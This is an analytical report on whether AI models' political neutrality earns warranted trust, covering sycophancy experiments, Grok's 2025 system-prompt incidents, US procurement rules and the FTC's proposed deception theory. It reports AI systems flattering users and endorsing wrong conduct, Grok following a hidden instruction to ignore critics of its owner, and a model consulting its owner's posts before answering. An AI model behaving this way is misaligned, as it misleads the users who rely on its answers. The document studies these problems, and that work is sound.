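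### Answers people like less can influence them more

Style also affects people's opinion of an assistant, though a less popular style isn't necessarily less persuasive. For *Users’ Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT’s Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) asked 937 American adults to look up one of six subjects with ChatGPT, including immigration, COVID-19 vaccines and motorway repairs. Most used GPT-4o, and their conversations lasted about six turns. The researchers then used language software to measure the style of the replies.

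People who received more complex replies rated their quality lower and found ChatGPT less likeable and less intelligent. Their ratings of its trustworthiness showed no comparable drop. Yet they ended up with more favourable views of vaccination, immigration and the repairs, and greater concern about climate change, after accounting for their initial views.

Xue and colleagues did not assign users to complex or simple replies. Users who asked for sources or step-by-step reasoning tended to get more complex replies, and these users may differ from others in how they respond to evidence. The result is still a reason not to treat satisfaction as a measure of influence. An answer that explains several perspectives will often be more complex than one that argues for a single conclusion, so a balanced assistant might be rather influential among people who don't much enjoy using it. This claim about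 balanced assistants is an inference, because Xue and colleagues measured complexity, not balance.

### Agreeable answers

Users may trust an assistant because it agrees with them, which is a more serious challenge to the developers' claim. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with personal disputes in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from cases where the forum had decided that they did. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

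Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effect of such answers. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had told one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

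| Effect of the agreeable reply, compared with the critical one | Imagined disputes | Real disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |
| Trust in the system's competence | 6% higher in the first experiment | 8% higher |
| Trust in its moral character | 6% higher in the first experiment | 9% higher |
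| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher in the first experiment | 13% higher |

People trusted agreeable answers more and were less inclined to repair the relationship. The gains in trust were small, less than half a point on a scale from 0 to 7 in the real disputes, but they favoured agreement over candour. OpenAI saw a similar reaction in April 2025, when the people who tried its flattering update liked it.

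In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Cheng and colleagues report that participants described the agreeable system as objective, fair or unbiased about as often as the other system. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the reply had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective. The researchers didn't control how objective people thought the source was, so this may partly reflect other differences between the participants. But it fits the worry that flattery does more harm when it seems impartial.

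Lower trust did little to protect participants from the influence of agreeable replies. Those who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought it came from another person, but agreeable replies affected both groups' judgement to a similar degree.

No group in the experiments talked to a neutral system. The critical version was told to disapprove of the user, which is also a slant, and people may prefer support to disapproval. A system that asked about the other person's side without passing judgement might have earned as much trust as the agreeable one. It's also unclear how many people in the real disputes had been in the wrong, so some may have been right to feel more confident after the system supported them. The imagined disputes are stronger evidence that support worsened people's judgement, because the forum had decided against the person in each of them.

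Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral group partly because people often interpreted neutral replies as approval. This is a problem for anyone who wants assistants to be neutral by withholding judgement. If a user says they read their partner's messages and asks how to bring up what they found, an assistant that answers only the question expresses no opinion, but the user may conclude that reading the messages was fine.

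These results may differ from Hall's because the participants were judging different kinds of answers. Hall's participants judged answers about public policy, where they may have wanted information, while Cheng's were given a judgment of their own conduct, or of conduct they imagined as their own. People might well want a fair summary of the death penalty debate but also want a friend to take their side in a quarrel. An assistant could therefore earn trust by being balanced about policy and agreeable about users' personal conduct.

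### Equal accuracy and unequal errors

Misplaced trust can do harm even when the trusted system is as accurate as its rival. Suppose, using invented figures, that two assistants each answer 1,000 factual questions and get 800 right. One is agreeable, and users accept 900 of its answers without checking. The other is balanced and mentions doubts, so users accept only 600 unchecked. Users of either assistant catch three-quarters of the mistakes in the answers they check and never reject a correct one. If mistakes are equally common among checked and unchecked answers, users accept 185 wrong answers from the agreeable assistant and 140 from the balanced one.

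| | Agreeable assistant | Balanced assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong answers that users accept unchecked | 180 | 120 |
| Wrong answers that users check but fail to catch | 5 | 20 |
| Errors users are left with | 185 | 140 |

Users of the agreeable assistant end up with 45 more errors only because they check fewer answers. The two assistants would score the same on an accuracy test. If people trusted the balanced assistant as much and accepted 900 of its answers, they would also be left with 185 errors.

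Less trust can also lead to more errors. Suppose people who doubt an answer guess instead of checking it, and their guesses are right 60% of the time. Users of the agreeable assistant would then make 180 errors by accepting its answers and 40 by guessing, or 220 in total. Users of the balanced assistant would make 120 errors by accepting its answers and 160 by guessing, or 280 in total. Doubt helps only people who have something better to rely on, and voters may not have that in a judicial election with almost no news coverage.

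Assistants with the same accuracy score can also differ in whether they challenge users' mistakes. If users were already right about 800 of the 1,000 questions, an assistant that always agreed with them would score 80%. It would correct none of their 200 mistakes and might make them more confident in those answers. A balanced assistant with the same score could be wrong about different questions than its users. It would then sometimes disagree with them, which would give them a reason to check their answers.

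### Trust and political use in 2026

Surveys suggest that Americans are wary of AI but use it anyway. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* covers a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 49% used chatbots and 59% distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly. Pew Research Center's June 2026 report on Americans and AI found that about four in ten use chatbots to search for information and 13% get news from them.

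Fewer people used AI chatbots for information about the midterms. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found that 8% of 5,273 adults were doing so in mid-October. Among that 8%, 76% looked for candidates' positions and 40% for suggestions on how to vote. About 3% of all adults, or several million people, were therefore seeking voting suggestions.

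Other estimates are higher, partly because they count different things. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, based on a Change Research survey of 1,892 people in May, found that 15% of voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, and predicted that many more would see AI summaries in Google's search results. Hall cites a survey he ran with colleagues in which about one in five Americans had already asked ChatGPT about politics, a much broader topic than one election.

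Of Pew Research Center's election users, 71% had asked a chatbot whether something they had heard or read elsewhere was accurate. This suggests some trust, since people don't usually check facts with a source they believe is biased or ill-informed, though the figures don't show whether they also checked the chatbot's answers elsewhere. But Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) reports that a Brennan Center study found at least one factual error in 32.5% of chatbots' answers about elections.

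None of these figures measures how many people think chatbots are politically neutral, and someone can distrust OpenAI as a company while thinking ChatGPT is fair. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment provides more direct evidence from around the start of 2026. Most participants who saw a blank screen had no strong opinion about the politics of chatbots, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Opinions may have grown stronger since, because politicians have kept arguing about the subject and newspapers have published tests of it. If they have, developers may find it harder to win trust through neutral behaviour, because many users will already have decided which side an assistant is on.

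### Can visible neutrality earn too much trust?

Visible neutrality could lead people to rely on an assistant more than they should. Research has found that people say they trust neutrally worded answers more, and that they resist an assistant they think is biased against them. The argument also depends on the assumption that this trust spreads from subjects where the assistant is visibly fair to subjects where fairness is no guide to accuracy. For example, someone who sees ChatGPT treat both sides of the abortion debate with care might believe it when it gives the wrong deadline for registering to vote.

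That assumption is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it. None of them gave people the same factual mistake in a balanced answer and in a one-sided one and counted how many noticed it. Such an experiment would be fairly inexpensive, and we would learn more about the risk from it than from another survey of trust.

Omissions may be more dangerous than mistakes. A reader who gets two well-written paragraphs, one for each side, may assume that nothing important is missing and stop looking. Rafael Batista, who studies AI's influence at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that reinforces voters' existing leanings, so that they "leave more confident" without necessarily learning more. A user would find this hard to notice. Batista's warning is expert opinion, not an experimental result.

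Neutrality could also reduce overreliance. A balanced answer to a question about values often gives no verdict, so the user has no conclusion to rely on too heavily. Setting out the disagreement may also remind users that they need to decide for themselves, or prompt them to read more. In the invented example, the balanced assistant did better because it expressed doubt, which led users to check. Real users may check, guess or switch to a more confident assistant, probably depending on the question and how much they care about the answer.

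Hall himself says neutrality is "not a panacea" and distinguishes it from truth. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that each person should decide for themselves. The reply favoured neither side, but it was a good reason to trust Gemini less. Google soon fixed the problem.

Hall also argues that companies shouldn't grade their own neutrality, partly because the public is unlikely to believe the results. He and his colleagues found that models' ratings of political bias often differed from people's, so a developer's score may not predict whether users will see its assistant as fair. He proposes letting the public judge instead, with outside organisations verifying what companies report. The public's ratings would better show whether people regard an assistant as neutral, but users in Cheng's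 experiments called a flattering system objective about as often as a critical one. Users' ratings therefore can't be the only test of whether an assistant deserves their trust.

Whether users should trust a neutral system depends on what they want from it. A high score for even-handedness is a reason to expect equally good essays for and against a policy. But someone who wants to know when the polls close needs evidence about how accurately the system answers such questions. Someone who wants advice about a quarrel needs to know whether the system ever tells people they are wrong.

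## Can disclosure replace neutrality?

Readers who know a newspaper's political line can allow for it, and some people think users of AI systems need similar protection. They think it matters much less whether a system is neutral than whether users know who configured it and for what purpose, and can change its settings or use a different system. The idea is attractive because a company can publish its instructions without anyone having to decide which position in a dispute is neutral.

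Disclosure protects users only if it covers whatever slants the answers and they notice it, understand it and can act on it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company describes its system's slant accurately and 40% of users read the description. If half of those readers understand which answers the slant affects, and half of those who understand check another source, the disclosure protects 10% of users.

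### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok is a useful test because several changes to its instructions became public in 2025. In February, soon after xAI released Grok 3, users asked it who spread the most misinformation on X, Musk's social network. Grok could display its reasoning before it answered, and users saw in that reasoning an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without approval, and that xAI had removed it. Someone who read only the final answer could not have known that Grok had left out sources critical of its owner.

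On 14 May, Grok's account on X began replying to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had changed the account's prompt early that morning without authorisation to dictate a response on a political topic. The company began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and promised to review future changes and monitor the answers around the clock. People noticed this change within hours because the remarks appeared under so many unrelated posts. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

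Because xAI published Grok's prompt on GitHub, outsiders could follow the edits it made in July. Early that month, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then deleted the line about political incorrectness, which made that line look like the cause. But in its apology on 12 July, the company blamed outdated code that was active for 16 hours after an update. It said this code included instructions to match the tone of other people's posts and not to worry about offending the politically correct, which led Grok to echo extremists. The same day, xAI restored a similar line on political incorrectness. This fits the company's explanation, but outsiders could not check that explanation by reading the published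 prompt.

That month, users also found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. The programmer Simon Willison found nothing in its system prompt that told it to do so. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that, as the company's product, it should find out what xAI or Musk thought. The line xAI added on 15 July, telling Grok to rely on its own analysis, was meant to fix this.

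Publishing prompts therefore made xAI easier to hold to account, and would probably have exposed the February instruction sooner. But it was also misleading in July, when the visible edit seemed to explain more than it did.

### What a published prompt leaves out

Three US campaign groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, would go further and consider requiring companies to disclose the system prompts of commercial models. Their *Comments* (2026) presents this as a direct answer to worries about hidden steering, since a system prompt exists to steer a model. The prompts are already written, so companies wouldn't have to produce anything new or take a position on whether their models were biased. The groups also cite the survey in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, in which 89% of participants supported some degree of transparency about system prompts.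 That is strong support for access to prompts, though people can want them published without intending to read them.

This proposal has limits, as the groups' own description of how developers build a model shows. They stress that post-training cannot produce a useful system unless people choose which answers to reward. A system prompt need not mention those choices, including the kind of reward that made ChatGPT flatter people in April 2025.

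Publishing the rewards used in training can tell outsiders what a developer intended, but they still have to test the model to learn what it does. Rewarding answers that users liked, for example, sounds harmless, and even OpenAI did not foresee the effects.

The same is true of the prompt. *Prompt Governance?*, a 2026 paper by Anna Neumann and others, describes research on system prompts as "fragmented" and sometimes contradictory about what they can achieve and how reliably. In the experiment by Lehr and colleagues, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to be unbiased did not change its preference for itself. If Google had published that instruction, users might have trusted the model more for no good reason.

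A developer's prompt also leaves out the deployer's instructions. Someone using a shop's help desk that runs on Claude could read everything Anthropic has published about the model and still not know that the shop had told it to recommend the most profitable kettle.

Outside testing can fill some of these gaps. An auditor could put the same questions to the consumer app and to the model through the API, using the published prompt. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the app's answers were one-sided but only 5% of those from the API were. The difference would probably come from something else in the app, such as an unpublished instruction, the user's stored profile or the search results. If both figures were 20%, the cause might be the published prompt or the training, and repeating the API test without the prompt would help to show which. An auditor who had only the app would see the slant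 but have little idea where it came from.

The three groups are more cautious about making companies publish test scores, because many benchmarks don't reliably measure what they are supposed to. They would rather use tests to check claims developers have chosen to make. This seems sensible for neutrality. For example, OpenAI could be required to support its 0.01% figure with a rate for political responses alone.

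### What the US government asks of its suppliers

US federal procurement rules already treat disclosure as a partial substitute for neutrality. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality requires it to be a nonpartisan tool. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

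Under that last exception, a vendor can comply by being open about a model's ideological judgments, for instance by disclosing its system prompt, without removing them all.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04 on how federal agencies should apply the order. Agencies must write both principles into their contracts for language models. At a minimum, vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary of how they built and tested the system, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for more, such as system prompts and the results of bias tests.

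Disclosure has a better chance of working in federal procurement than in the consumer market, because a federal agency has lawyers and technical staff who can read a model card, and it can refuse to sign the contract. The order's idea of neutrality is less convincing. Its examples of objectionable ideas include critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism, all associated with the American left. A model could avoid all of these and still lean to the right, and people on the left would probably not accept a standard that applied to slant in only one direction.

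### The FTC's theory of deception

The order applies only to what the government buys. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a similar approach for AI systems sold to anyone. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concerns Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that mattered to their decisions.

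The argument starts with advertising. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* reports that the FTC believes AI companies have told people, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems produce the best answers the technology allows. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the agency's evidence includes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".

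The FTC adds that people have learned to trust these systems on subjects from homework to health. It cites a figure of over 90% for accepting answers without further fact-checking, taken from a Forbes column about Anthropic's research. Steptoe reports this as a share of occasions, while PPC Land reports it as a share of users. The difference matters because someone who checks one answer in 20 accepts 95% of answers unchecked but does still check some.

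The FTC concludes that consumers reasonably expect a system to aim for accuracy unless told otherwise, so a company that deliberately steers answers towards a different objective without disclosing it is probably deceiving them. The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to correct what the developer considers "historical injustices" in the facts. The reason for the steering doesn't matter, and National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) lists ideology, avoiding controversy and limiting legal liability among the possible reasons. The theory doesn't cover honest technical mistakes, although a company could still get into trouble for misrepresenting how often its model makes them.

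A company can escape liability by changing what consumers expect, but its disclosure must "dispel the notion that the system is designed to give the best answer possible". A sentence buried in the terms of service isn't enough, and a single notice that later disappears into small print probably isn't either. The more a system departs from what people would otherwise expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be.

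The FTC applies the same reasoning to state laws, which it was originally asked to address. An executive order of December 2025 told it to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI Act, whose revised version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FTC thinks the act could push developers to alter accurate answers to avoid liability for discrimination. If they did so without telling users, it argues, complying with the act would not be a defence, and federal law would override any state law that forced them to deceive users. No court has ruled on this theory.

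The Commission approved the proposal 2–0 and took comments until 31 July. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version seems to have appeared before December 2026. Even a final version would not be a binding rule, but companies could learn from it what kinds of cases the FTC might bring.

### What the theory would and wouldn't forbid

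Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, reads the FTC's legal argument as covering what a company claims about its model, not the model's answers. That is narrower than the proposal's title, which suggests that the Commission would punish inaccurate or left-wing answers. On Moriarty's reading, a company could build an openly progressive or conservative chatbot as long as it never implied that the chatbot was anything else. This is close to the view that disclosure can replace neutrality.

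The case for such a rule is fairly strong. Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment showed that users have little chance of detecting a hidden goal by themselves. Companies already have to back up their claims about other products. In FTC (2026), the Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asks for evidence of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". Grok's February instruction is a better example than the hypothetical developer who corrects history. It was a hidden line telling a "truth-seeking" assistant to ignore sources critical of the company's owner. xAI's explanation that an employee acted alone would complicate a case about deliberate steering, but users were misled either way.

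The theory also applies outside politics. Moriarty points out that people might reasonably expect an assistant to recommend products that serve their interests, not an advertiser's. By the FTC's logic, a company whose assistant favored advertisers' interests would have to clearly disclose that to users.

Developers might sometimes need to disclose even a policy of neutrality. If someone asks whether the minimum wage should rise, and the assistant withholds a verdict because its developer doesn't want it to take sides, the developer has put its own objective ahead of the user's request. OpenAI and Anthropic publish this policy, but in long documents that few users are likely to open. The FTC has not explained where ordinary safety training ends and ideological steering begins, so a developer can't be sure whether such a document is enough.

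### Objections to the proposal

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that no unaltered model exists against which to measure distortion. Although a single statement can be accurate or inaccurate, they argue that a model's overall behaviour can't be, just as a search engine's ranking can't. This is a legal version of Raz's baseline problem. The objection is strong against a requirement of overall accuracy but weaker against a rule banning hidden instructions, because telling a model to disregard one man's critics is steering on almost any baseline.

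Their constitutional objection is harder to answer. They ask readers to imagine an agency forcing newspapers to either change their editorial practices or print a prominent notice admitting an ideological aim. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as protected expression, and the groups think decisions about how to train and instruct a model deserve the same protection. In *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects the Commission to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

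Whether the government can require a notice depends largely on what the notice has to contain. American law generally lets the government make companies disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". The wording of a system prompt may well qualify. A declaration that a company puts ideology ahead of accuracy probably doesn't, because the company may sincerely disagree. For example, a developer might train its model to mention slavery when explaining a present-day difference in wealth, believing that the answer would be inaccurate without it. If an official disagreed and required the declaration, the developer would have to describe its own view of the facts as a distortion.

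The FTC's examples add to this worry because they include correcting "historical injustices" and "equity", but nothing comparable from the right. The three groups argue that a later Commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines, and say they would oppose that too.

In *Comments of Free Press*, Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), who work for the advocacy group Free Press, dispute the assumption that correcting for bias makes a system less accurate. They point to training data that is incomplete or reflects past discrimination. If a hiring model has learned from employers who overlooked good applicants from one group, adjusting it could improve its predictions, but equalising results regardless of applicants' abilities could make them worse. The FTC's theory needs to distinguish these cases rather than treat every such correction as a departure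 from accuracy. Jindia and colleagues also contrast the FTC's new approach with its earlier AI cases, which dealt with claims that could be checked, such as the claim that a chatbot could replace a lawyer.

Opposition has also come from outside the administration's usual critics. In *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026), the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, shares the Commission's concern about state regulation and counts more than 1,800 AI-related laws pending across the country, most of them in the states. But it wants the FTC to focus on state laws that interfere with interstate commerce and stay out of what it calls "algorithmic speech policing".

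The claim about consumers' expectations also needs stronger evidence. The three groups note that the FTC cites no survey of what people believe about AI systems, and that the advertisements it quotes make different promises. Grok is advertised as giving "unfiltered answers" and Claude as giving "safe" ones, which suggests that companies compete partly on how they configure their models. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, most people who had received no warning held no strong opinion about chatbots' politics, which is different from confidently expecting neutrality. However, the FTC counts a practice as deceptive even when it misleads only a "significant minority".

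Moriarty identifies a related problem in the FTC's own precedent. In a case against International Harvester over tractors that could spray hot fuel, the FTC refused to treat silence about a danger as deception, because almost any silence might then count as deceptive. It now avoids that precedent by finding an implied promise in the general appeal of AI systems, but courts may think this stretches the idea of a promise too far.

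### Do notices protect people?

Even a lawful, well-written notice might not reduce the influence of a slanted system. Labels made no significant difference in the bookshop, and recognising a partisan chatbot's bias didn't seem to protect people from it. A company could meet the FTC's standard on deception and still shift its customers' opinions nearly as much as it would without a notice.

A blunter warning can have more effect, but not always a good one. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about political bias made people resist truthful arguments. A permanent notice that a system "prioritises other objectives over accuracy" could do similar harm, because users would not know which answers to doubt.

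More specific notices might avoid both problems. A reader who sees "This shop pays us when you buy this book" knows what to discount, and one who sees "this answer covers only the arguments in favour" knows what to look for next. Neither notice requires a company to admit to an ideology. But the bookshop's labels were fairly specific and had little effect, so this is still a guess that should be tested with answers about politics. Arnold & Porter expects companies to ask the FTC where such notices should appear, how often to repeat them and how to explain a model's behaviour without overwhelming people. Those are mostly questions about human attention, so experiments would answer them better than legal analysis.

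### Slants that come from governments

These rules assume that the company knows about the slant and has hidden it. That assumption fails when a government causes the slant through the training text, which Waight and colleagues found already happens. The Oversight Board found a reluctance to criticise restrictive governments, which may have the same cause. Developers might also have caused it, perhaps unintentionally, by being cautious about local laws.

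A company can't disclose a slant it hasn't noticed, and publishing its system prompt would reveal nothing about this one. This slant also wouldn't fit the FTC's theory easily, because nobody at the company chose it. Regular tests comparing answers about different governments would serve users better, with the results published regardless of outcome.

Governments can also influence models more directly. A federal contract is valuable, and a developer that trains one model for all its customers may adjust it to suit the largest buyer. The three groups fear that the FTC's vague standard would lead companies to change lawful answers to be safe. If a developer did this to please a regulator, users would get answers shaped by an undisclosed political objective, which is what the FTC says it wants to prevent.

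### Letting users choose the slant

Users might pay more attention to a setting than to a notice because they have to choose the setting. Offering such a choice is consistent with OpenAI's principle of keeping the user in control and with the exception in Trump's order for judgments that a user asks for. A person who selects a conservative assistant knows roughly how it will lean, and has as much right to it as to a conservative newspaper. The three groups add that people help shape an assistant's answers through their instructions and follow-up questions, and that Americans have a constitutional right to receive ideas their government thinks are false.

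The worry is that people will choose whatever confirms their views, and the evidence on this is mixed. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred agreeable answers about personal disputes, but in studies of political answers by Hall and by Stray and colleagues, they showed little or no preference for answers that favoured their own side. None of these studies gave people a lasting choice between openly labelled assistants and then followed their opinions, as a study would need to do to settle the question.

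Choice also depends on accurate labels. Gab's supposedly conservative chatbot, Arya, leaned left in the *Washington Post*'s test, so conservatives who chose it for support, or liberals who chose it to hear the other side, may not have got what they wanted. Independent testing would help here too, and testers could check a label such as "conservative" without first agreeing on what a neutral answer is.

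A user's setting can't override instructions that rank above it. If a user selected "balanced" in an app whose deployer had told the model to promote a campaign, the deployer's instruction would normally take precedence. Many people will also never open the settings. If 20% of users (an invented figure) chose their own slant, the default would still shape the answers of the other 80%, so the developer would have to decide how neutral to make it.

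Users also don't always choose the slant they get. An assistant may infer someone's politics from its memory of old conversations and lean their way, and the result may look the same as if they had asked for it. Asking for a one-sided answer to a particular question is the clearest kind of choice, because the user knows that the answer will be one-sided and can ask for the opposing case next. A standing preference is easier to forget. Someone who set a preference for conservative arguments while preparing for a debate in March might still be getting them in October, when they ask how a ballot measure would affect their rent.
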